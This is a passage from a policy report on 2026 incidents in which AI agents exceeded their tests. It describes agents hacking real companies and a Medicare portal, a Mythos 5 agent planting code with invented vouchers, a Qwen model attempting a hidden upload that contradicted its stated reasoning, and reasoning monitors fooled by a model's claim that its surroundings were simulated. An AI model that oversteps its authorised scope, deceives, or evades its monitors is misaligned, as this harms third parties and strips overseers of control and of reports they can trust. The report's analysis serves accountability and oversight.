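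The shared scenario makes the breaches hard to count. Irregular said that models from several customers had attacked the same real domain, so Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case and OpenAI's case probably had the same victim. Anyone who adds up the developers' disclosures may count that victim more than once.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the weakness is in the "evaluation supply chain", the outside firms and environments that developers rely on for tests. That explains why four competitors had similar accidents within months, but not why some models stopped and others continued.

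### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

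In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no harm from this, although the agent briefly gained access to an isolated machine where a member of the public who had become suspicious was testing the code, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper that Willison reproduces. Most of the 19 actions were failed attempts or misuse of online services, so few would count as intrusions.

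AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour and published its account on 4 August. It told OpenAI only on 3 August, six days after finding the problem. Outsiders can confirm more of this case than of the Irregular ones, because much of the activity took place in public on GitHub, a code-sharing site. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules and helped notify the affected users.

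AISI reports that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, which means that Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine affected runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8 percent figure depends heavily on which models AISI happened to run most. It is also weak evidence about ordinary use, where customers do not usually ask a model to solve a hacking challenge and the developers' filters are on. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when the prompt was correct.

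The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. One agent's misconduct could therefore raise the count for others. AISI said it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

Anthropic's numbers give a far lower rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But Anthropic did not specify in its July post how many of those runs had an open connection. If 1,000 did, the rate among them would be 0.6 percent. The two rates therefore cannot show whether Claude behaved better in Anthropic's tests than in AISI's.

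### METR's collection of 44 incidents

Commentators often mention the test breaches together with a larger group of 44 cases from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR compiled the list for a risk assessment conducted in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so the list predates the July disclosures. Most of the cases are not intrusions into anyone else's systems.

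METR drew the incidents from three sources:

- It selected 18 from its own tests of the companies' models. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those it considered most interesting after a quick review.
- An AI agent searched public documents and found 24 with enough detail to include. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, supplied 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three.
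- Companies in the assessment shared two anonymously.

The count cannot be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. It also cannot be used to rank the developers, because Anthropic, which supplied seven times as many public cases as OpenAI, may have published more detail. A rise in the count would not prove that agents were getting worse, since METR adds cases as it finds them.

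METR graded each case by how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in their logs. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 for part of the scoring, although seven of the cases came from that model's own system card.

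METR believes that most of the collection's 24 public cases happened in real use, which suggests that agents also overstep their instructions outside artificial hacking exercises, though usually with milder results.

METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed. Several undisclosed cases came out later in the year. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had not disclosed for weeks that its agents were using the site as a message board. Outside researchers then reported an undisclosed attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a public software library. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents.

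### Misconfiguration or loss of control

The developers first blamed the breaches on people setting up the tests badly. In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). The models had instructions to attack, a false assurance that nothing around them was real, and an open connection. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target would not by itself have exposed the mistake. A human tester with the same instructions might have attacked the same company, and could reasonably have blamed the organisers.

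The intrusions also required little skill. Irregular said the site with the shared name lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could have broken into it, so the case showed nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic still maintained in September that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

Some reporters described the Irregular cases as escapes. Nolan (2026) wrote that Claude "broke out" of its test environment, but Anthropic's post contradicts this. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet.

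But access alone does not explain what the models did next, and the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. On 9 September the company withdrew much of its July interpretation and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It identified two forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

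Anthropic's researchers took pieces of evidence that Mythos 5 had seen during its incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 percent of its steps.

The researchers then reran the model from the point just before it committed to its attack and added stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside the test in about 45 percent of reruns, much as before. It abandoned its original route in every rerun only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

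The other models' conduct was also worse than the July post implied. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed without checking that the exercise included it. The research model had stopped on its own, which Anthropic had cited as grounds for "cautious optimism", but it continued in most reruns.

These experiments are limited because Anthropic ran them on its own models, relied on AI graders for much of the analysis, and used reruns that do not exactly reproduce the original conditions. METR has agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, on much better terms than it had at OpenAI, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

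On the evidence so far, the breaches were failures of both security and control. Human error put real companies within reach, and the models' choices determined whether an attack followed and how long it lasted. AISI's results support this, because five of its seven models had the same internet access and did nothing that AISI considered out of scope, although some may have lacked the ability. The breaches also meet the modest definition of loss of control, since no person had directed an attack on a real company and nobody intervened during runs that involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. They do not meet the severe definition, because Anthropic found that each model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and made no attempt to hide its actions.

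Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct in AISI's tests "genie behavior". A genie grants a wish by means that nobody would have approved, and the term also fits the Irregular cases. One remedy is to give clearer instructions. Anthropic suggested in July that clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

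Later evidence makes that doubtful. AISI's prompt did name the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits immediately before an action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Developers need barriers that work even when a model ignores its instructions.

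Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably have caught the behaviour, but that another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### How lawmakers used the run of cases

By early August, members of Congress could point to several companies instead of one. In the 6 August interview that his office posted, Rep. Ted Lieu cited the succession of hacks and compared the AI Kill Switch Act to car crash testing. He said the act would not slow companies down as they build their models but would apply "after you complete your model", if the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw.

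The crash-test comparison does not fit the cases that prompted it. A manufacturer crash-tests its own car on its own track, but the tests in these breaches harmed outsiders. A power to shut down a finished model would not have protected them. His bill also excludes structured testing, where all the Irregular cases began.

In a letter to Zuckerberg on 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for model evaluations (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also rejected "misconfigurations" as an excuse. She asked Meta to answer 18 questions by 7 September, including when it had detected the breach, when it had told the victim, whether it had informed any federal agency and whether there had been earlier cases. Meta had not publicly answered any of them.

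She summarized the evidence less carefully, describing "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" and the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access. The second phrase fits OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach but not Meta's model, which had found the connection open, as she had explained one paragraph earlier in her letter. Anthropic's later investigation did not find malice either, but it did find recklessness, which supports her view that a configuration error did not fully explain what happened.

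Supporters of the FRONTIER Act drew on the same cases. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew about the breaches only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that licensed outside organisations should verify developers' safety measures. Google's silence, which came to light six weeks later, considerably strengthened their point about disclosure. Their proposal for outside verification needs qualifying, because Irregular was already an outside tester and the breaches happened in its environments. Outside verifiers would need containment rules wherever they run dangerous tests, and someone other than their customers would have to check that the verifiers follow those rules.

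## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to look up figures on public spending, and it broke in when the website did not supply them. OpenAI found the intrusion in August, while searching its records for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and told the agency in September.

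### What the agent did

The agent's task was to research spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal used mostly by researchers. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

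OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had clearly been telling the agent "no".

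The portal held statistics on subjects including vaccinations, subsidised medicines and the organ donor register, according to Dnews' *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα*. These aggregate figures did not identify anyone. Some of what the agent obtained was not public at the time but later became public, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026).

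OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The government also said that personal Medicare details did not appear to be affected. Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent viewed, but gives no source. OpenAI's email is better evidence, but it is the company's own account, and settings files like those the agent read sometimes contain passwords.

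The agent's conduct on other government websites is less clear. In September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said its interactions with three other sites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". That seems inconsistent with the later report that it had tried to get non-public data from the Institute, although the attempt may have been only a request that the site refused. OpenAI has since notified the government about a sixth site.

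Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggested that the Medicare portal intrusion could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. A person had directed Claude in the earlier Mexican intrusions, but the Australian case may be the first publicly known case in which nobody directed the agent to break in.

### Ninety-seven days to a public statement

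The table uses dates in eastern Australia, where the intrusion happened early on 19 June. Most accounts give the US date, 18 June.

| Event | Date | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | 88 |
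| The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion | About 19 September | 92 |
| Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 22 September | 95 |
| Albanese announces the intrusion | 24 September | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives OpenAI's delay as 84 days, counting from the date of the intrusion in American time to the date of the email in Australian time.

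For 54 of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It said it spent the other 29 "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company later said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Those 29 days mattered because the flaw was still there. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, almost three months after the agent had used it. For about a month, OpenAI knew of a way, unknown to the government, to run commands on one of its servers, and another attacker could have found the same flaw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, describes an early September meeting between Marles and OpenAI's Sam Altman, where the company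 could have raised the matter in person. Marles said Altman did not mention the intrusion, though Altman may not have known about it.

Albanese criticised OpenAI for sending the notice to a public mailbox. Services Australia had set up the mailbox for security tip-offs, so it was a reasonable place to report a flaw, but a company whose own model had broken in could have contacted senior officials directly. The agency checked the mailbox once a day, and its staff saw the email about 35 hours after it arrived.

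The government was responsible for much of the delay after that. In its email, OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for 12 days. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The public learned of it two weeks after the email, about half the time OpenAI had taken to report what it found.

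### What the government could check

Services Australia had not detected the intrusion itself. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

After the email arrived, the agency's penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, helped confirm that the flaw existed. Their finding showed that the agent could have entered as OpenAI described, but it did not show which files the agent had read. Albanese then announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. He said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network.

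The government has not published the findings of its later review, so outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's account the portal's logs support. For comparison with private victims, the table includes Hugging Face and Monash IVF, a fertility company that reported a theft of patient data in December 2026. iTnews' *Monash IVF says hackers used social engineering to copy patient data* does not describe that theft as involving AI.

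| | Hugging Face | Services Australia | Monash IVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it learned of the intrusion | Its own monitoring | OpenAI's email | It identified the access itself |
| Help with the investigation | Outside forensic specialists | ASD and other agencies | Not stated, though it notified the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| What it knew about the intruder | Little, until it compared evidence with OpenAI | The developer's name, from the email | Nothing it has made public |
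| What the public has seen | A timeline from the company's own logs | Ministers' statements, OpenAI's email and internal messages | A preliminary list of the kinds of data copied |

Australia's government had much more power than either company. It could call on an intelligence agency, its prime minister could complain directly to Altman, and parliament could question OpenAI in public. But Hugging Face was better able to check OpenAI's account because it already had its own record of the attack. Services Australia started with OpenAI's account and had to look for evidence that was 12 weeks old.

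Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* describes a 2024 audit that rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". In May 2026, a month before the intrusion, the Australian Government warned agencies in a security advisory that frontier AI increased the risk from legacy systems. The statistics portal was a legacy system, and after the breach the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

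OpenAI holds the agent's transcript, which could help explain why the agent went past the portal's restrictions. A criminal investigation might have given police a way to demand the transcript, but none began.

### The Sydney hearing

On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his opening statement, in which he apologised for models accessing government websites "in ways they were not directed to". His reference to more than one website is another reason to doubt that only the Medicare portal was affected.

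Kwon conceded that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" and that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He made voluntary promises that the company would now notify affected parties immediately, monitor models more closely during training and review its agents' activity back to November 2025. He also called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", which suggests that a less capable attacker could have got in too.

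Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* says both companies acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and that both would welcome a legal duty to do so. Anthropic told the committee that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, but this was also a company reporting on its own records.

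Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, asked about law enforcement at an October hearing of the same inquiry. The Australian Federal Police replied in writing the next month that it had not received a formal report of a crime or started a criminal investigation, and saw no need for further action "at this stage".

Some of the most useful evidence came out later, when Gallagher tabled the government's emails and text messages on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The documents gave the public a detailed account of the government's delays, which a hearing about OpenAI's conduct could not easily have provided.

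### The laws that already applied

Australian law already prohibited computer intrusions. In September Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", and Albanese said the government would consider referring it to the police. The police statement implies that nobody had made a formal report by early November. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made one itself.

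Whether OpenAI committed an offence is unsettled. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, while the Associated Press called the question unclear. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges on a technicality. The main difficulty is probably intent, because no person at OpenAI chose to enter the portal. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, alluded to this when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

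Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information. That duty did not apply if the agent reached only aggregate statistics and file names. Had it applied, it would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data and had a poor record of meeting the duty. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the agency processed only 27 percent of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

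### The planned law

Australia's move towards AI legislation began before the government or OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response FED* (2026) said existing laws would remain "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Albanese changed course in July, when he confirmed plans to legislate national AI standards.

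The breach influenced what the standards might contain. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review by several government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese went further the same day, promising mandatory safeguards and a new regulator that could penalise AI companies. The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) correctly points out, although many headlines described the safeguards as settled.

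UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six planned obligations for AI companies:

- maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government promptly about incidents;
- allow independent assessments of their models;
- publish their safety frameworks;
- keep up with changes to the standards.

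The government expected to publish more details by the end of 2026 and introduce a bill in 2027. At the start of December there was no bill, and a company in OpenAI's position could still choose whether to report.

A reporting deadline that ran from the day OpenAI documented the intrusion would have shortened the 83-day delay by at most 29 days. Shortening the other 54 days would require a law that made developers monitor their agents more closely. The Australian plan includes detecting incidents among developers' responsibilities, according to Arab 48, but how much this helps will depend on how specific the standards are. Albanese also said the standards would set out a proper way to notify the government, which should prevent another report from going to a mailbox that staff check only once a day.

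Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. This could encourage disclosure, but the government has not said how soon they would have to report. A long deadline might protect a company that waited a month, as OpenAI did.

The review also asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that it would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the intrusion. In a case like this one, they could point to OpenAI's decision to run the agent without its usual safeguards. Harm would be more difficult to prove, because the agent seems to have taken only aggregate statistics and file names, and Albanese called the direct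 consequences "minor".

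## Cohere's report on a Qwen model and the senators' letter

Most developers that disclosed test breaches in 2026 reported on their own models, but on 26 October Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported on a competitor's model. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes how a model from the Chinese company Alibaba tried to upload a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test. Cohere's sandbox blocked the attempt. Two US senators cited the case 23 days later in a letter to the official in charge of the White House's AI task force.

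The senators cited this case as part of a growing cyber threat, but it was not an AI-assisted intrusion because the model did not enter anyone else's system.

### The blocked upload

Alibaba released the open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in August as an early preview of the design for Qwen4, its next generation of models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, described running compressed versions of the model on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine.

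Cohere was testing the model on a Microsoft benchmark for AI security analysts, as Constantin reported in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026). The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, tried to upload a short test string to the Beijing server and checked whether the upload had worked.

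Cohere wrote that, on a laptop with normal network access, the request would have reached the server "before anyone noticed". That is plausible, but the server might still have refused the file. The test string was also placeholder text, not private data.

A monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have predicted no network activity. Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet, so the upload failed regardless of what the model wrote. The word "secretly" in the headline of Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) is an overstatement, because the article describes only a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its actions.

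### How often it might happen

Cohere said the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests. It projected that there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million agent actions in that time. That figure uses the upper limit of the rate, and at one in a million there would be 10.

The projection also depends on the two numbers being in the same unit. Constantin gives the rate per call and the projection per "turn", while Reuters uses "actions" for both. If an agent makes several calls in a turn, the weekly total could be higher.

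A rate estimated from only a few cases is very uncertain. If Cohere had seen one attempt in 150,000 calls, the best estimate for 10 million calls would be 67, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 370. The rate might also differ for other kinds of work, since Cohere found the behaviour in a security exercise. These would be attempts, which a company could block, as Cohere did.

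When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This is weak evidence against the original finding, because the behavior could be rare. If each call had a one in 100,000 chance of producing an upload attempt, a researcher would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

### The follow-up tests

Cohere tried to find the trigger more quickly by giving the model the beginning of its own network command and sampling hundreds of completions. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the model tried an address from which servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, although its sandbox contained none. The address is local to the cloud machine, so this result doesn't show whether the model would send data to China.

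Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. The most common watchlisted host was an Alibaba file proxy.

According to The Indian Express, critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour and had not measured how often it happened unaided. Cohere's percentages support this objection. A command to save a download needs an address to download from, so adding the option made the model very likely to write some address. If all four percentages have the same base, watchlist hosts made up about 13 percent of the addresses before the change and 25 percent after it. Their share roughly doubled, while the raw percentage for those hosts rose 46-fold.

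Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without any such help, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. That is a fair defence of the original finding, but the follow-up percentages show only which addresses the model tends to write once it has started a network command. They don't measure risk in ordinary use, where Cohere's own rate suggests that the model very rarely starts a command like this unprompted.

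In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a temporary disk in memory, which required administrator rights. When this was blocked, the model used a Linux technique to gain administrator status inside the container. Other developers' agents worked around restrictions in a similar way in 2026, and the model's workaround did not involve a Chinese server.

### A training habit or a deliberate mechanism

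Cohere said the upload attempt could be a harmless leftover from training, or Alibaba could have deliberately built in a way for the model to "call home". The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports Cohere's view that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say which explanation is right.

The first explanation is that the model learned the behavior in training. Developers train agents by putting a model through thousands of practice environments and rewarding it for completing tasks. If Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default, and might occasionally do so in a task that did not call for it.

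Under the second explanation, someone at Alibaba trained the model to contact a particular server, perhaps only under rare conditions. This could be hard to detect because the model would behave normally in almost every test. Surveying the machine and sending a test string would also be sensible first steps for a program preparing to steal data.

The evidence favours the training habit over a backdoor, though not conclusively. The security company Check Point replayed the behaviour and reported on 29 October that the destinations varied (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). A mechanism for collecting data would usually need to send it to a server the collector controlled. One researcher analysed the traces Cohere released and concluded that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor (The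 Indian Express).

Either a habit or a hidden mechanism could produce the mismatch with the model's reasoning, so the mismatch does little to distinguish between them. The server's Alibaba Cloud address does not establish that Alibaba would have received the file, because Alibaba Cloud rents storage to other companies.

Researchers could learn more by finding out who controlled the storage address and whether it appeared in Alibaba's training environments. Alibaba could answer the second question and perhaps the first. Reuters could not immediately reach the company for comment outside business hours, and neither Cohere's post nor TechCrunch's same-day report included a response from Alibaba. Cohere had published its post over a weekend, only three days after the test.

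### Cohere's interest in the result

Cohere sells models to businesses and governments as a provider of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a customer can control without depending on a foreign supplier. Qwen is a free alternative. Cohere pointed out that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026. This explains why customers might care about the finding, but the figure covers every Chinese model and measures downloads, not use. Nick Frosst, one of Cohere's founders, said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", though the reported attempt came from a single preview model.

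Cohere published its post a week after the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In it, the company called on governments to clarify whether such restrictions also cover Chinese models running on government computers. If they did, Cohere would have fewer competitors for government contracts.

However, Cohere does not benefit from suspicion of every open model, because it had released its own most powerful model as open source earlier in 2026, as BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* reports. Another founder, Ivan Zhang, said he was not asking for full regulation of open-weight models. He also said that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation" and that Cohere's own models had behaved oddly in training, which a company that wanted only to accuse Alibaba would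 probably not have volunteered.

Cohere also made its claim unusually easy to check. After developers asked for more evidence, it published the raw traces and a script for reproducing the behaviour. Anthropic published no transcripts of the Chinese espionage campaign, and outsiders could not run the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can test what Qwen does because its weights are open, but they cannot tell from the weights why its developer trained it that way.

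### The letter to Jay Clayton

On 18 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton also heads the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created on 4 October to recommend how to oversee AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The senators had written to Clayton in October to ask for a national strategy on AI safety and cyber defence.

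Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026) lists four kinds of incident that the senators cited. They do not include the Hugging Face breach, for which there is much better evidence.

| Incident cited | Source behind it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI found flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use | Researchers' disclosure of the flaws in October | Confirmed that the flaws became public; unclear whether attackers used AI to exploit them |
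| Rogue AI disrupted banking services | None identified | Unclear; disputed if it refers to JPMorgan Chase |
| Data breaches at Japanese companies | None identified | Unclear whether AI played a part |
| A Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China | Cohere's post and traces | Attempt confirmed; motive unclear |

The PHP case is the best support for the senators' warning that AI is making it easier to find software flaws. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after the flaws became public. But administrators sometimes take a site down to repair it, so an outage alone does not prove an attack. AI can also help defenders find flaws before criminals do.

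The banking item in the senators' letter is the hardest to assess. A software problem had disrupted some services at JPMorgan Chase shortly before the letter, but the bank said there was no evidence the outage was cyber-related. If the senators meant a different incident, they should have identified it, because blaming "rogue AI" is a much stronger claim than reporting a software fault.

The senators' letter also followed other large outages that officials and commentators were linking to AI. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, suggested that new AI running on outdated systems could have caused them, including one that grounded US flights for hours. He cited someone in the technology industry whom he would not name. The day before, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had said there was "no possible way" that the aviation agency's AI planning platform had played a role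 in the grounding. Investigators traced it to a router upgrade at a radio site in Arkansas. Microsoft blamed its own outage on a network upgrade and ruled out AI and a cyberattack. These explanations come from the organisations responsible for the failures, but they are more specific than Mullin's second-hand theory.

### What the senators kept from Cohere's account

The senators described the Qwen case more carefully than the banking one. They referred to an attempted connection during testing and noted that the episode did not establish deliberate malicious behaviour. This was Cohere's most important qualification, and some headlines had given the opposite impression.

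Freedom Bunker's account of the letter does not mention the rate of fewer than one in 100,000, the clean result when Cohere repeated the prompt, or the possibility that the model had picked up the behavior in training. It says the sandbox blocked the attempt, but attributes that statement to Cohere, not to the senators. The rate matters most for policy because a reader who learns only that a Chinese model tried to contact China could easily assume that it does so regularly.

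The four cases also differ in kind. One is about finding flaws, another is a reported disruption, and in a third the Qwen model tried to send a file out of a test. Only the Japanese breaches are clearly intrusions, and AI's role in them is uncertain. The four cases gave the senators several reasons to worry about cybersecurity, but they are poor evidence that AI-assisted intrusions are increasing.

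### Whether the requests depend on the Qwen claim

The senators asked the White House to protect critical infrastructure, financial institutions and widely used software. They also wanted faster deployment of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. The PHP flaws alone justify more work on defensive tools, and banks and infrastructure would need protection whether or not Cohere had tested Qwen.

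The senators' request for agent standards is the one most closely related to Cohere's finding. It does not depend on Alibaba's motive, because a rule that agents may connect only to approved addresses would stop an upload whether it came from a habit learned in training or a planted mechanism. Supporters of a ban on Chinese models would have more need to show that the behaviour was deliberate or specific to those models. The senators' reported requests do not include a ban.

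Clayton had already said on 17 October that his task force was working on a different remedy, incident reporting by AI companies. He cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying of developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

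That principle is easier to apply to Anthropic, which ran its own agents, than to Alibaba, whose model Cohere had downloaded and run itself. US officials would also find it harder to get training records from a Chinese company. Standards for agents would therefore be more useful in a case like this if they covered the organisations that run open-weight models as well as the developers. The task force has 120 days from its creation to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due at the beginning of February 2027.

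## Whether existing reporting laws would have covered these cases

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already required AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the breach probably did not count as one. New York and Illinois had enacted laws with the same definition, but neither takes effect until 1 January 2027.

None of the three laws was a response to the breach. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed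 the breach.

### The definition the three states share

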